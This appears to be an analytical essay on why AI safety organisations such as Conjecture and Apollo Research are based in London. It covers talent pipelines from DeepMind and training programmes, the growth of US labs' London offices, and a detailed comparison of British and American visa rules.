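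Conjecture grew from four people in late 2021 to at least 22 by 2023. In its launch post, it asked for infrastructure engineers with supercomputing experience and promised pay to match the biggest technology companies, so it was at least trying to attract the sort of people who work at DeepMind. It also accepted Alignment Forum posts as job applications. This is a good way to find talented amateurs, but experienced DeepMind engineers are unlikely to have written many.

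When Apollo Research launched, it named its starting members but not their previous employers. At least one had worked at Conjecture. Apollo also said its salaries were below competitive levels, and it still needed $1.4 million to cover its first year. A researcher with a secure job at DeepMind would have had to care a great deal about AI deception to accept those terms.

The public biographies of Leahy, Miotti, Rumbelow and Erwan don't list a job at DeepMind either. This partial count could easily have missed a former DeepMind engineer or two, with more than 20 people at Conjecture alone. But if DeepMind had been the main source of staff, at least one of these people would probably have worked there.

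Geoffrey Irving is the clearest case of someone leaving DeepMind for safety work in London, but he joined AISI rather than an independent organisation.

Other former DeepMind employees have started or joined London organisations that tend to have much more money than a safety nonprofit. David Silver, one of DeepMind's most distinguished researchers, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The same article reported that Simon Bouton, who had run DeepMind's operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up. Jordan Hoffmann left for the AI company Inflection, and Microsoft then chose him to lead its new AI hub in London. Journalists write about the most prominent departures, so less senior people may have joined safety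 organisations without press coverage. Still, researchers who are ready to leave DeepMind can clearly find other offers in London.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post he wrote in 2023 soon after starting Apollo, Hobbhahn suggested that people with experience of leading research rarely start organisations because the big labs usually hire them. If he is right, DeepMind may have reduced the number of safety founders in London by hiring some of the best candidates.

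### Learning from people who stay at DeepMind

A DeepMind researcher can help a safety organisation without joining it. A few hours a week is enough to supervise a trainee, comment on a draft or give a talk, and the researcher keeps their salary and access to large models. This is much easier to arrange than a hire. It helps a founder less, though, because a mentor can tell a team that its experiment is flawed but won't be there day to day to help fix it.

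LISA invited speakers to its office, which must have been easier in the same city as DeepMind. But Hobbhahn thought good mentors were scarce. Many of them had full-time jobs at big labs, with plenty of computing power and excellent colleagues, and mentoring lots of newcomers wasn't very exciting by comparison. He argued that new organisations would help, since their junior staff could learn to mentor by doing it.

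Access to mentors also sets London apart from Paris or Zurich more than from San Francisco. Most of the field's lab-based mentors are probably in the Bay Area. A founder who mainly wanted advice from lab researchers would have had a good reason to go there, and could have occasionally video-called someone at DeepMind.

### Recruits from MATS, ARENA and LASR Labs

Training programmes are a more likely source of staff for a small safety organisation. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says it has supported 446 researchers. That total covers Berkeley and London, and Kidd doesn't divide it by city or say where the researchers went afterwards. If a quarter of them had spent time in London, they would outnumber the roughly ninety people at the five London organisations that publish headcounts.

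A founder might hire ARENA's graduates to build and run experiments, while employers can judge from a project at LASR Labs or MATS whether someone can finish a piece of research. A few months in these programmes doesn't turn a newcomer into a senior researcher, so founders still have to look elsewhere for someone to lead a team.

Rumbelow founded a company after MATS, but LISA's founders and Hobbhahn both noticed that many other participants struggled to find jobs. This made hiring easier for anyone starting an organisation nearby. A founder at LISA could watch someone work for several months, ask their supervisor about them and then offer them a job in the same building.

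Like LISA, the programmes can't explain why Conjecture chose London, but they might have been a reason for an organisation to stay, or for someone to start one there in 2024. By then, a founder in London could recruit newly trained people without having to persuade them to move.

### Whether there was talent to spare

Hobbhahn's post is the most detailed argument that AI safety had more good people than jobs. He wrote it during a hiring round at Apollo, and estimated that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire. He thought these applicants alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations. Many of them could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did. He had also seen MATS, ARENA and similar programmes, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood, turn away people who he thought could contribute.

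His best guess was that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job. The higher one included people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He pointed out that most industries accept that new staff contribute little for the first few months, but AI safety organisations could insist on people who were useful from the first day. He thought this was convenient for the organisations but a bad sign for the field.

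Hobbhahn didn't think independent research was a good alternative, because grants were hard to get and almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. He wanted funders to pay for small groups to try working together for about six months, and suggested MATS as a good place to start. So he saw the programmes as a source of co-founders as well as employees.

He acknowledged that he had no solid method for his estimate, couldn't publish the numbers behind it and had an obvious bias, since he had just started an AI safety organisation himself. He also discussed the more awkward possibility that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research and already have jobs, in which case the surplus consists of people whom several employers have rejected. He replied that it's hard to predict who will be exceptional, and that even exceptional researchers get more done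 with a team around them. I find this fairly convincing as a reason for donors to fund more organisations. It's less reassuring to a founder who has money for only five salaries and little room for hiring mistakes.

The Bay Area also had a surplus of talented people. Hobbhahn's examples included two training programmes that Redwood had run in Berkeley, and most of the labs on his list had their headquarters in California. If both places had a surplus, a new organisation could have found staff in either. London's advantage was the people who couldn't or wouldn't move to California. In 2022, those who wanted to work on alignment could apply to DeepMind, join Conjecture or look for a grant, but had few other choices.

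### The American labs start hiring in London

That began to change in 2023, the year Apollo was founded. OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the US and praised the city's "exceptional talent pool". Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* quotes Anthropic's Pip White using almost the same phrase about Britain. LISA's founders had made much the same point about the city's researchers and engineers, but they were describing people whose skills nobody was using, whereas a lab that opens a large office plans to use them.

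Anthropic has taken space for 800 people, about four times its present London staff, in the area around King's Cross that developers call the Knowledge Quarter. According to TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*, White wrote that the company already had more than 200 employees in the city, including around 60 AI safety researchers. Those researchers outnumber Apollo's entire European staff.

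OpenAI's research team was smaller. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported that the company had around 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the US. Two months later it had about 200 people there, though these included sales, policy and customer support staff, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The new office will have room for 544 people. Neither company has promised to fill all its desks, and many of the new staff will work in sales rather than research. But Chen said that the London team would be responsible for important parts of OpenAI's research, including work on developing models safely, so OpenAI will want to hire some of the same people as Apollo.

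OpenAI has already been recruiting from DeepMind, as Chen acknowledged when the company announced its London expansion (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*).

The immediate effect on small safety organisations is probably bad. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* quoted a warning from Dan Hyde, who runs the recruitment firm Erevena, that the American companies were making it harder for local start-ups to hire the best people. Hyde was talking about start-ups in general, but safety organisations also have to compete with Anthropic, which can offer a safety researcher nearly the same work with more computing power and closer access to its models. Someone who turned down a job at Anthropic in 2022 because it was in San Francisco may now be able to work for the company in London.

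Some people worried that new organisations would tie up researchers who might otherwise work at a lab. Hobbhahn tried to reassure them in 2023 that funding a new organisation would do little harm, because Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had much more money, status and computing power and could probably hire anyone they really wanted. Those advantages seem a bigger problem for Apollo now that two of the three labs have large plans for London.

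### Whether the labs will add to the pool

Tom Wilson, a partner at the venture capital firm Seedcamp, was more optimistic. He argued that researchers whom OpenAI hires early in their careers will later start new labs in Britain, and that this could matter more than the first round of jobs. His remarks appear in *OpenAI's London Gambit* (2026), an AI-written article in The Daily Perspective. Labs such as OpenAI could also enlarge the pool of researchers sooner, by bringing experienced people to London from abroad or by training graduates whom a ten-person organisation has no time to teach.

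DeepMind is the obvious test of Wilson's argument because it has hired young researchers in London for more than a decade. Silver's company suggests Wilson is right about new labs, but the early staff of Conjecture and Apollo suggest that safety organisations may get little of the benefit, at least for a long while. After six years at a lab, a researcher has learned to work with very large computing budgets and has probably become used to the pay. Venture-funded AI companies can offer something similar, but nonprofits usually can't.

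Anthropic's safety researchers may turn out differently because they already work on the problems that safety organisations care about. If one of them becomes frustrated with the company, an independent group is a natural next job. Sixty such people would make a real difference to a cluster of about ninety. But most of them have good jobs for now, and the process Wilson describes takes years.

The labs also make it less risky to join a small organisation, because staff can hope to find work at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind if it closes. This may help founders recruit cautious people, particularly those with mortgages, but it also makes it easier for them to leave for a lab.

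I suspect the labs are depleting the supply of experienced researchers much more than the supply of beginners. If Hobbhahn was even roughly right about the surplus, a few hundred research jobs won't absorb everyone who wants to work in AI safety, and the labs will keep turning away many graduates of MATS and ARENA. A founder in London can still hire those graduates, but finding someone to supervise them is harder than it was in 2023.

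London probably still has less competition for staff than the Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have most of their senior staff, but the gap is narrowing, partly because of ordinary AI companies. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, announced plans for a London headquarters, and The Next Web reported that London now has more AI companies with at least 50 employees than San Francisco does. Engineers who want an AI job in London have far more choice than they did when Conjecture was founded.

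### Google moves its AI leadership to California

While its rivals were expanding in London, Google was moving control of its AI work to California. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had already moved from London to Mountain View, took over. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of Google's work on AI coding, also moved to California. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian lab, in 2023, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the distance had complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places.

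Google and Hassabis say he changed jobs because he wanted to spend more time on science. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes a less friendly explanation involving a struggle for control. For anyone trying to hire in London, the reason matters less than what his researchers do next. Google says London remains an important hub, and Hassabis is staying there. Google is also moving teams into a new eleven-storey building in King's Cross, so the 2,000 jobs are not about to disappear.

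Some DeepMind employees may leave. 凤凰网's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes considerable shock inside the London lab. Some employees feared that the research culture Hassabis had protected was ending as commercial pressure grew. A former DeepMind executive, now at a rival company, said that several employees had been in touch to say they were ready to leave.

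This could be a rare opportunity for safety organisations. A researcher who joined DeepMind for the science and doesn't want to spend years improving a commercial coding product might take a pay cut to study deception instead. If that researcher has a reason to stay in London, Apollo is a much more plausible employer than it was a year ago.

But the employees in the Financial Times report were talking to someone at a rival, and the most visible departures have also been to rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* that Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind predicting protein structures, left in June, a day after another prominent Google researcher left for OpenAI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding in London, so an unhappy DeepMind researcher can join either and keep commuting to the same station.

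The longer-term effect depends on where Google trains its next generation of researchers. People learn to lead large AI projects by working alongside someone who already does, and more of those people are now in Mountain View. If ambitious young researchers follow them, DeepMind will add fewer experienced people to London's labour market each year, even if its headcount there stays the same. Safety organisations wouldn't notice this at first, because they hired few people from DeepMind. They might notice it later, if fewer senior researchers in the city had time to supervise projects in the training programmes.

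## Hiring Europeans and other foreigners after Brexit

Until the end of 2020, a German engineer could take a job in London without a visa. Free movement between Britain and the European Union then ended, more than a year before Conjecture became a registered company, so all the organisations in the London cluster have had to hire Europeans under the stricter rules. Leahy and LISA's founders still described hiring foreigners as a strength of the city. They were comparing London with the United States, and hiring Europeans can be much easier in London than in San Francisco even though it is harder than it was in 2019.

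### What Brexit changed

Most EU citizens who move to Britain for work now need a visa. Irish citizens don't, and Europeans who lived in Britain before the end of 2020 could apply to stay. Some Europeans who had studied at British universities could therefore join a London start-up in 2022 as easily as a British graduate.

The system that replaced free movement made it harder for a London company to hire a German in 2022 than in 2019, but easier to hire an Indian or an American. In the changes around January 2021, the government suspended its annual limit on sponsored skilled workers, stopped making employers advertise a job in Britain first, and cut the general salary threshold from £30,000 to £25,600.

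Brexit probably did the most harm to people starting their careers informally. Before 2021, someone could move from Warsaw to London with some savings, do a few months of contract work for one research group and then join another. A Polish citizen can still visit for up to six months but can't take a job, and a new organisation usually has no licence to sponsor anyone. This matters in AI safety, where people often try out a project together before anyone can offer a proper salary.

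### The British routes

The Skilled Worker visa ties a person to an employer that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has approved. According to the government's guide, *Skilled Worker visa*, the job must be on a list of eligible occupations and pay at least £41,700 a year or the "going rate" for that occupation, whichever is higher. An employer that isn't yet approved can apply for a licence, which costs £611 for a small business or charity and £1,682 for a larger organisation. The application usually takes about eight weeks.

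According to the guide's page on lower salaries, someone with a relevant science or engineering doctorate can earn as little as 80 per cent of the going rate, provided the salary is at least £33,400 and the occupation qualifies for the discount. If the going rate were £50,000, the minimum would fall to £40,000. People under 26, and those who recently studied in Britain, can earn as little as 70 per cent, or £35,000 in this example, but they can stay for only four years on those terms. A 28-year-old with a doctorate from Munich would get only the first discount.

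These thresholds have risen quickly, the general one from £25,600 in 2021 to £38,700 in April 2024 and £41,700 in July 2025. The government has also raised the English requirement above B1 (intermediate), according to Mondaq's *Navigating the UK Skilled Worker Visa*. Neither change is likely to stop an organisation hiring an experienced machine-learning engineer. They matter more for junior operations staff and for research assistants without a doctorate in a qualifying subject.

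Hiring a foreign worker involves visa costs as well as a salary. The worker pays a visa fee and a health surcharge, which gives access to the National Health Service. The government set the surcharge at £1,035 a year for most adults in February 2024, and the worker has to pay it in advance for the whole visa. The employer pays for a certificate of sponsorship and the immigration skills charge, a tax on hiring from abroad. Since December 2025 that charge has been £480 a year for a small employer or charity and £1,320 for a large employer.

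Decisions on visa applications from abroad normally take about three weeks. Skilled Workers could traditionally apply to settle permanently after five years, but in 2025 the government proposed making ten years the normal wait, with shorter periods for high earners and some other groups. People who had moved to London expecting to settle after five years had reason to worry.

The Global Talent visa suits researchers better but can be hard to get. It requires no employer, minimum salary or language test. Holders can change jobs freely, work for several organisations or start a company, and many have been able to settle after three years. Applicants usually need an approved fellowship or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or the Royal Academy of Engineering. An endorsement requires evidence that the applicant is a leader in the field or likely to become one, and a talented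 newcomer with two blog posts and a good reference from MATS may not have that evidence.

Recent graduates can also apply for the High Potential Individual visa, which opened in May 2022. Applicants must have earned a degree in the previous five years from a listed leading university outside Britain. They can stay for two years, or three with a doctorate, and don't need a job offer or a sponsor, so a new organisation can hire them without applying for a licence. The visa doesn't lead directly to settlement, so they eventually have to switch to another one to stay longer. In November 2025 the government roughly doubled the number of universities on the list and limited the route to 8,000 applications a year.

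For graduates of eligible universities, this visa is the closest thing Britain has to the old freedom to arrive and look around. It opened about two months after Conjecture was incorporated, so it can't have been much of a reason for Leahy to start the company there, though he could use it to hire. Apollo's founders could have taken it into account.

### The American routes

An American company that wants to hire a foreign researcher usually starts with the H-1B, a visa for jobs that need at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts three years, and an employer can extend it for three more. Congress limits new H-1Bs to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities (Maurer 2026, *USCIS Completes H-1B Lottery*), so a European doctorate doesn't qualify a researcher for the extra 20,000.

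Far more people want H-1B visas than can have them, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services holds a lottery each March. In 2022 and 2023, roughly one registration in four won. A start-up that found an engineer in April would have to wait eleven months to enter the lottery, and would probably lose. Even if it won, the engineer couldn't start work until October.

In a rule from December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (2025) replaced the purely random draw with one that favours better-paid workers. The department sorts salaries into four levels by comparing them with what others earn in the same occupation and area. Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds* explains that a person gets one entry in the draw at the lowest level and four at the highest.

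Before the first weighted lottery, the department expected workers at the lowest level to have about a 15 per cent chance of selection, and those at the next three levels to have chances of 31, 46 and 61 per cent. It assumed that about as many people would register as before. The actual odds in March 2026 were probably better, because large outsourcing companies cut their registrations by 92 per cent, according to government figures in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026).

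Small AI safety organisations tend to do badly in the weighted visa lottery. A frontier lab that pays a new researcher at the top of the local scale gets four entries, while an organisation that offers the same person much less might get one or two. The labs can therefore offer both higher pay and a better chance of a visa.

But many AI safety organisations are nonprofits, and some nonprofits can avoid the lottery. Universities, government research organisations and certain nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit, according to Miller Mayer's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026), and can apply at any time of year. To qualify, a charity has to do research as a fundamental part of its work. An alignment laboratory in Berkeley might well qualify, but a campaigning group such as ControlAI's American arm almost certainly would not.

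The biggest gap in the usual argument about visas and London is that some US employers are exempt from the H-1B visa lottery. Conjecture, as a for-profit company, would have had to enter the lottery. If Rethink Priorities, Apollo's original sponsor, qualified for the exemption, Apollo might have been able to hire Europeans in Berkeley without it. Apollo lost that option when it became a for-profit company.

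The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, also has no annual limit. A scientist can qualify by winning a major international prize or meeting at least three of eight criteria, including published research, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance and high pay. A machine-learning researcher with well-cited papers and a record of reviewing for conferences may have a good case. The government approves most O-1 petitions, but lawyers mainly file strong ones, so the approval rate is a poor guide to an ordinary new graduate's chances.

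Foreigners who graduate in a scientific subject in the US can work there for up to three years through Optional Practical Training, which gives an employer several chances at the H-1B visa lottery. London's advantage is therefore in hiring people who trained in Europe or Asia.

### The $100,000 fee and its proposed successor

In September 2025, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) barred new H-1B workers from entering the US unless their employer had paid $100,000. Government charges had ordinarily been between $2,000 and $5,000, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump's $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* (2025). The order exempted most people who were already in the US and changing from another visa, such as foreign students, so it most affected European graduates who had never lived there.

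Universities and nonprofits that were exempt from the lottery still had to pay the fee. The states that sued the government complained that the fee made hiring at public universities harder. For about ten months, an exempt nonprofit in Berkeley lost much of its advantage over a company when it hired someone from London or Berlin.

Some employers paid, and USCIS approved more than 700 of their petitions, but by the government's count, new H-1B applications at American consulates fell by 97 per cent. The share of lottery registrations from people with American advanced degrees rose from 45 to 66 per cent, evidently because employers turned to candidates already in the country.

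Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. On 8 June 2026, a court in Massachusetts ruled that it was an unconstitutional tax and struck it down, then paused the decision four days later, as CUPA-HR's *District Court Stays Order to Vacate H-1B Proclamation Fee* (2026) recounts. On 24 July, an appeals court refused to keep the fee in force while the government appealed. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay on Order Finding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that USCIS agreed on 28 July to stop collecting the fee but said it would start again if a court lifted the order.

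President Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation in September 2026 for another year. At the end of that month, the court order still stopped the government from collecting the money, so an employer who filed a petition then didn't have to pay. An employer planning to bring someone over in late 2027 can't be sure of avoiding the payment, because the appeals court could overturn the order.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a second fee of $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual limit. This one would also cover foreign graduates already in the US. Government estimates cited in Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) put the revenue at about $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly the fee multiplied by the 85,000 visas available, so the government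 seems to expect employers to keep using all of them.

The government chose a more conventional procedure this time and invited public comments until 24 September. If it makes the rule final, employers would pay only after winning the lottery. Universities and other exempt research organisations would pay nothing. Being small or a charity would not by itself exempt an employer (Alston & Bird, 2026), so a five-person AI safety nonprofit that did no research would owe as much as Google.

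### A German graduate with two offers

Suppose a 28-year-old German finishes a machine-learning doctorate in Munich and, at the start of December 2026, receives job offers from two small AI safety companies, one in London and one in San Francisco. She has no partner or children and has never lived in Britain or the United States.

In London she could take a three-year Skilled Worker visa. At 2025 rates, the application would cost £769 and the health surcharge £3,105, and her employer would pay £525 for the certificate and £1,440 for the skills charge. The total is £5,839, or £6,450 if the company also needs a licence. It is probably slightly higher now, because the licence fee has risen from £574 to £611 since 2025 and other fees may have risen too. Munich's main universities are on the government's list for the High Potential Individual visa, so she could take that instead for about £4,000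 and spare her employer most of the work.

Her chances in London are very good, because there is no lottery. The Home Office will normally grant the visa if the company has a licence, the job is eligible and the salary is high enough. She could start in late January or February. If the company has to get a licence first, March is more realistic.

In San Francisco, her employer would enter her in the next lottery, which SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* (2026) confirms is in March 2027. Workers selected in the last lottery could start on 1 October, so if she won, she would start in October 2027, ten months after the offer. At the second pay level, where the department predicts a 31 per cent chance of selection, she would have a 48 per cent chance of losing both the 2027 and 2028 draws. At the top level, that chance would be about 15 per cent.

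| Route for the German graduate | Government charges | Chance of success | Likely start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London, Skilled Worker | About £6,000 for three years | Very high if job and employer qualify | January to March 2027 |
| London, High Potential Individual | About £4,000 for three years | Very high while places remain | January or February 2027 |
| San Francisco company, H-1B under the rules of autumn 2026 | $2,000 to $5,000, plus $2,965 for an optional faster decision | Roughly 15 to 61 per cent a year, depending on pay; perhaps better | October 2027 |
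| San Francisco company, H-1B with the proposed fee | $105,000 to $108,000 | Unknown, since the fee would put off some employers | October 2027 |
| Exempt research nonprofit in the Bay Area, H-1B | $2,000 to $5,000 | High if the nonprofit qualifies | Spring 2027 |
| Bay Area employer, O-1 | Several thousand dollars, mostly lawyers' fees | Depends heavily on her research record | Spring 2027 |

The table leaves out lawyers' fees except for the O-1, where they are hard to avoid. It also leaves out the worst case, in which the courts restore the 2025 fee and the government adds the new fee on top of it. A company hiring her from Germany could then owe more than $200,000 before paying her any salary.

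London's advantage is speed and certainty more than cost. Without the six-figure fees, the government charges for an American visa can even be lower than for a British one. But a start-up with a year of funding can't plan around an employee who has a one-in-three chance of arriving in ten months, so it would hire somebody else.

The difference almost disappears if her American offer comes from an exempt nonprofit. She would have a good chance of starting in the spring, and the fees would come to a few thousand dollars. In January 2026, the same nonprofit would have needed a large donation to cover the $100,000 fee then in force.

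### An Indian graduate and a founder

An Indian with an equivalent doctorate from an Indian university would face the same Skilled Worker visa charges, salary rules and path to settlement in London. She could not use the High Potential Individual visa, because the government's lists of eligible universities up to 2025 included none in India. She would need a licensed employer or a Global Talent endorsement.

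In the US, the Indian candidate would have the same odds as the German in the visa lottery, but Indians usually wait much longer than Germans for a green card. Workers need one to stay permanently, since an H-1B normally runs out after six years. American law limits the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so many Indians wait more than a decade, often renewing their work visas in the meantime. The long-term case for London is therefore stronger for Indians than for the Europeans Leahy mentioned.

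Founders have a different problem, since most work visas are designed for people who work for someone else. Britain has an Innovator Founder visa for people whose business idea an approved body judges to be new, viable and able to grow. It replaced two earlier founder visas in April 2023, and its holders can apply to settle after three years. Because the visa was designed for commercial companies, a founder of a research nonprofit would have trouble presenting a plan to study deception in AI models as a scalable business, and would be better off with a Global Talent visa.

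The US has no direct equivalent. A founder with a strong record can use the O-1 visa, with the new company as the petitioner. Since January 2025, the rules have explicitly allowed people who control a company to get an H-1B through it, but the first approval lasts only 18 months and the company must still win the lottery. Germans can also get an E-2 visa if they put substantial money into an American business they own or control, but Indians can't, because India has no suitable treaty with the US. The E-2 also doesn't cover nonprofits or suit founders whose money comes from donors or American investors.

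A foreign founder with few publications would usually find London easier, while one with an outstanding record could probably manage in either place. This is only limited help in explaining the actual founders' choices. Leahy is German-American, and Erwan and his colleagues were already in Britain. Of the founders in the London cluster whose backgrounds are public, Hobbhahn fits the visa explanation best, though he has never said it was his reason.

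### Apollo's grants of up to £10,000

Moving to London is still expensive, especially for families. In a 2025 briefing, the New Britain Project, a think tank, put the visa costs of a skilled worker with a family at up to £30,000, almost ten times the cost in other leading science countries. The £30,000 figure is plausible, since at the rates then in force, the charges for a couple with two children on five-year visas came to about £29,700 if one parent worked for a large company. Most of that was the health surcharge.

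Apollo advertised a temporary job as an EU policy researcher with support from AI Futures Grants, a government scheme to help what it called the next generation of AI leaders move to Britain. The successful candidate could claim back up to £10,000 for visa fees, the health surcharge, travel and living expenses, subject to conditions. The advertisement is undated but mentions preparations for the French AI summit of February 2025, so it probably appeared in late 2024 or early 2025.

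The £10,000 grant would cover the £3,874 that the single German in the example would otherwise pay herself, and leave more than £6,000 for flights and temporary housing. It would cover less than half of the fees for a family of four on five-year visas. The job lasted only six months, with a possible permanent offer afterwards, so a parent might reasonably hesitate to move children to another country for it, even with the grant.

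The post was for a specialist in European Union policy to advise on the EU's AI Act. Apollo wanted someone near London, or in Brussels and willing to travel. Before Brexit, a candidate in Brussels could have taken the London job without a visa, so by reimbursing visa costs, the British government's grant partly made up for a barrier that the same government had created.

It also came too late to explain why Apollo's founders chose London in 2023, though it could have helped them recruit once they were there. In 2025 the government announced a larger fund of £54 million to pay for visas and relocation, but this was for top research teams, and a ten-person AI safety organisation was unlikely to receive much of it. The New Britain Project welcomed the fund but still thought the Global Talent visa was too expensive. A five-year visa cost about £5,900 in 2025, mainly because of the immigration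 health surcharge.

### What organisations did when American rules tightened

Visas alone do not decide where AI safety organisations go. Despite the $100,000 US visa fee, BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and Apollo opened an office there. Courts were still considering the fee for much of that year. Both organisations presumably valued the American staff they could hire, or the people they could move by other routes, more than easy access to European graduates.

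Visas are also a much smaller problem for an organisation that plans to hire mostly Americans. BlueDot, for example, doesn't need a visa for a Californian operations manager. US visa rules would have been a more serious obstacle for Conjecture in 2022, because it recruited from around the world.

The dates fit Leahy's argument reasonably well. When he made it in 2022, the random lottery already existed and gave a European outside the US poor odds. The fee came three years later, so it has strengthened the case for hiring in London but can't have influenced the founders' original choices.

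Fox and colleagues' visa argument fits the training programmes better than the companies, because a scholar who starts in three months can't wait for the H-1B lottery in March and a start date in October. But the American rules on short visits and exchange visas, which don't involve the lottery, matter more for a ten-week programme than the H-1B does.

### Why not Paris, Berlin or Zurich?

The German graduate could work in Berlin without a visa because she is a citizen, and in Paris because France is in the EU. Switzerland isn't in the EU, but its free-movement agreement lets EU citizens take jobs in Zurich after fairly simple registration. In all three cities, her employer would need no sponsor licence and would pay no skills charge. London is the hardest of the four European cities for her to move to.

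A founder who mainly wanted to hire EU citizens near several frontier labs could make a good case today for choosing Zurich over London. Zurich has a leading technical university and a large Google office, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened research offices there. LISA's claim that London was the only city outside the Bay Area with all the major labs is therefore a weaker argument for London than it used to be.

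Other European cities appear to be gaining from the American restrictions. *Europe becomes the new safe harbor for global AI talent*, an April 2026 column in IO+, named France, Switzerland and the Netherlands as the main beneficiaries and claimed that more technology workers were moving from the US to Europe than the other way. It gave little evidence and appeared before the courts stopped the fee. But London probably did not attract everyone whom American rules turned away, because several nearby cities are easier for Europeans to enter.

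The result changes for people from outside the EU. The Indian graduate would need a permit in all four cities. Germany's EU Blue Card is fairly generous and can lead to permanent residence in under three years. Zurich is harder, because Switzerland sets small annual quotas for workers from outside Europe and usually expects employers to look for a local or EU candidate first. London's rules are expensive to comply with, but they are the same for an Indian, an American and a German, and most of them face no quota.

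London does best for teams of mixed nationality. Brexit also ended free movement for British people, so a British engineer now needs a permit to join a company in Berlin or Paris, and in Zurich has to fit within a quota. A founding group of two Britons, a German and an Indian would need two visas in London and three in Berlin. In Zurich, only the German could avoid the quotas.

Most of the London organisations started with at least some people who were British or already had the right to live in Britain. Moving to Berlin would have made things easier for some team members, but it would have meant leaving a city where others needed no visa. An all-German team would need a different reason to choose London.

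## Being close to the British government and the AI Security Institute

When LISA's founders argued for London, they said the British government took AI safety seriously. At the start of 2022, the government had no team that tested AI models for serious dangers. Almost all the government action they had in mind took place between March and November 2023, so it matters a lot when a founder chose London.

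| Date | British government | AI safety organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | – | Conjecture registers as a London company |
| March 2023 | Ministers announce a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT | – |
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers give the taskforce an initial £100 million | – |
| 29 May 2023 | – | Apollo Research announces itself |
| June 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces a global AI safety summit; leading labs promise early access to their models | – |
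| September 2023 | The taskforce publishes its first progress report and names outside partners | LISA opens |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces AISI, which will take over the taskforce's work | – |
| 30 October 2023 | The taskforce publishes its second progress report | Apollo becomes a taskforce partner |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and launches AISI | Summit delegates see Apollo's research |

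Conjecture was founded before anyone had proposed the government programme, so the programme can't have been why Leahy picked London. The founders registered the company 13 months before the taskforce had a budget. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the taskforce was by then called, the responsible ministry still employed only one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, who had three years of experience. Leahy did make use of the location later, and by 2023 he was spending a good deal of time on British policymakers.

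The £100 million could more plausibly have influenced Apollo, because it came five weeks before Apollo's launch, and the founders may well have noticed it. But the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* contained little about deceptive AI and was mostly about productivity, public services and "sovereign" British capability. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, and they valued safety largely because it would help people trust and adopt the technology. Assembling a team of eight with a research plan and a budget also takes longer than five weeks. At most, the taskforce probably encouraged people who had already chosen London.

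The taskforce was already recruiting researchers when LISA opened, so LISA's founders may have wanted to be near it. Only the founding years of Leap Labs and ControlAI are public, so it is unclear what their founders knew about the taskforce at the time.

AISI itself could only have attracted organisations that arrived after October 2023. GovAI's 2025 office is a plausible example. BlueDot, however, moved its head office out of London when AISI was larger and better connected than ever. This is some evidence that AISI doesn't keep organisations in London, but BlueDot runs online courses, so it needs much less from government researchers than a company that tests models.

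### What being nearby gives

The half-hour journey that LISA's founders advertised matters most when an official needs an answer quickly. Geoffrey Irving had been at AISI for only a few days when colleagues asked for help wording the Seoul Commitments, the promises AI companies made at the second AI summit in May 2024, so that the technical details would be right. Officials usually ask someone they already know, and people get to know each other more easily when they can meet for coffee.

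Informal meetings can also change what people work on. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls visiting the institute while deciding whether to take a job there. He asked what there was to do if others were already handling evaluations, and somebody replied, "What do you think?" He wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. After joining, he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. A conversation like this is less likely on a video call, because people tend to schedule calls when they already know what they want to discuss.

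Staff can switch between a government institute and an independent group in the same city without moving house. By the time Fox and colleagues announced LISA, AISI had hired some of the centre's residents. The taskforce's first researchers included people who had worked at DeepMind and others from American safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on the public governance of technology, also joined the taskforce on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society.

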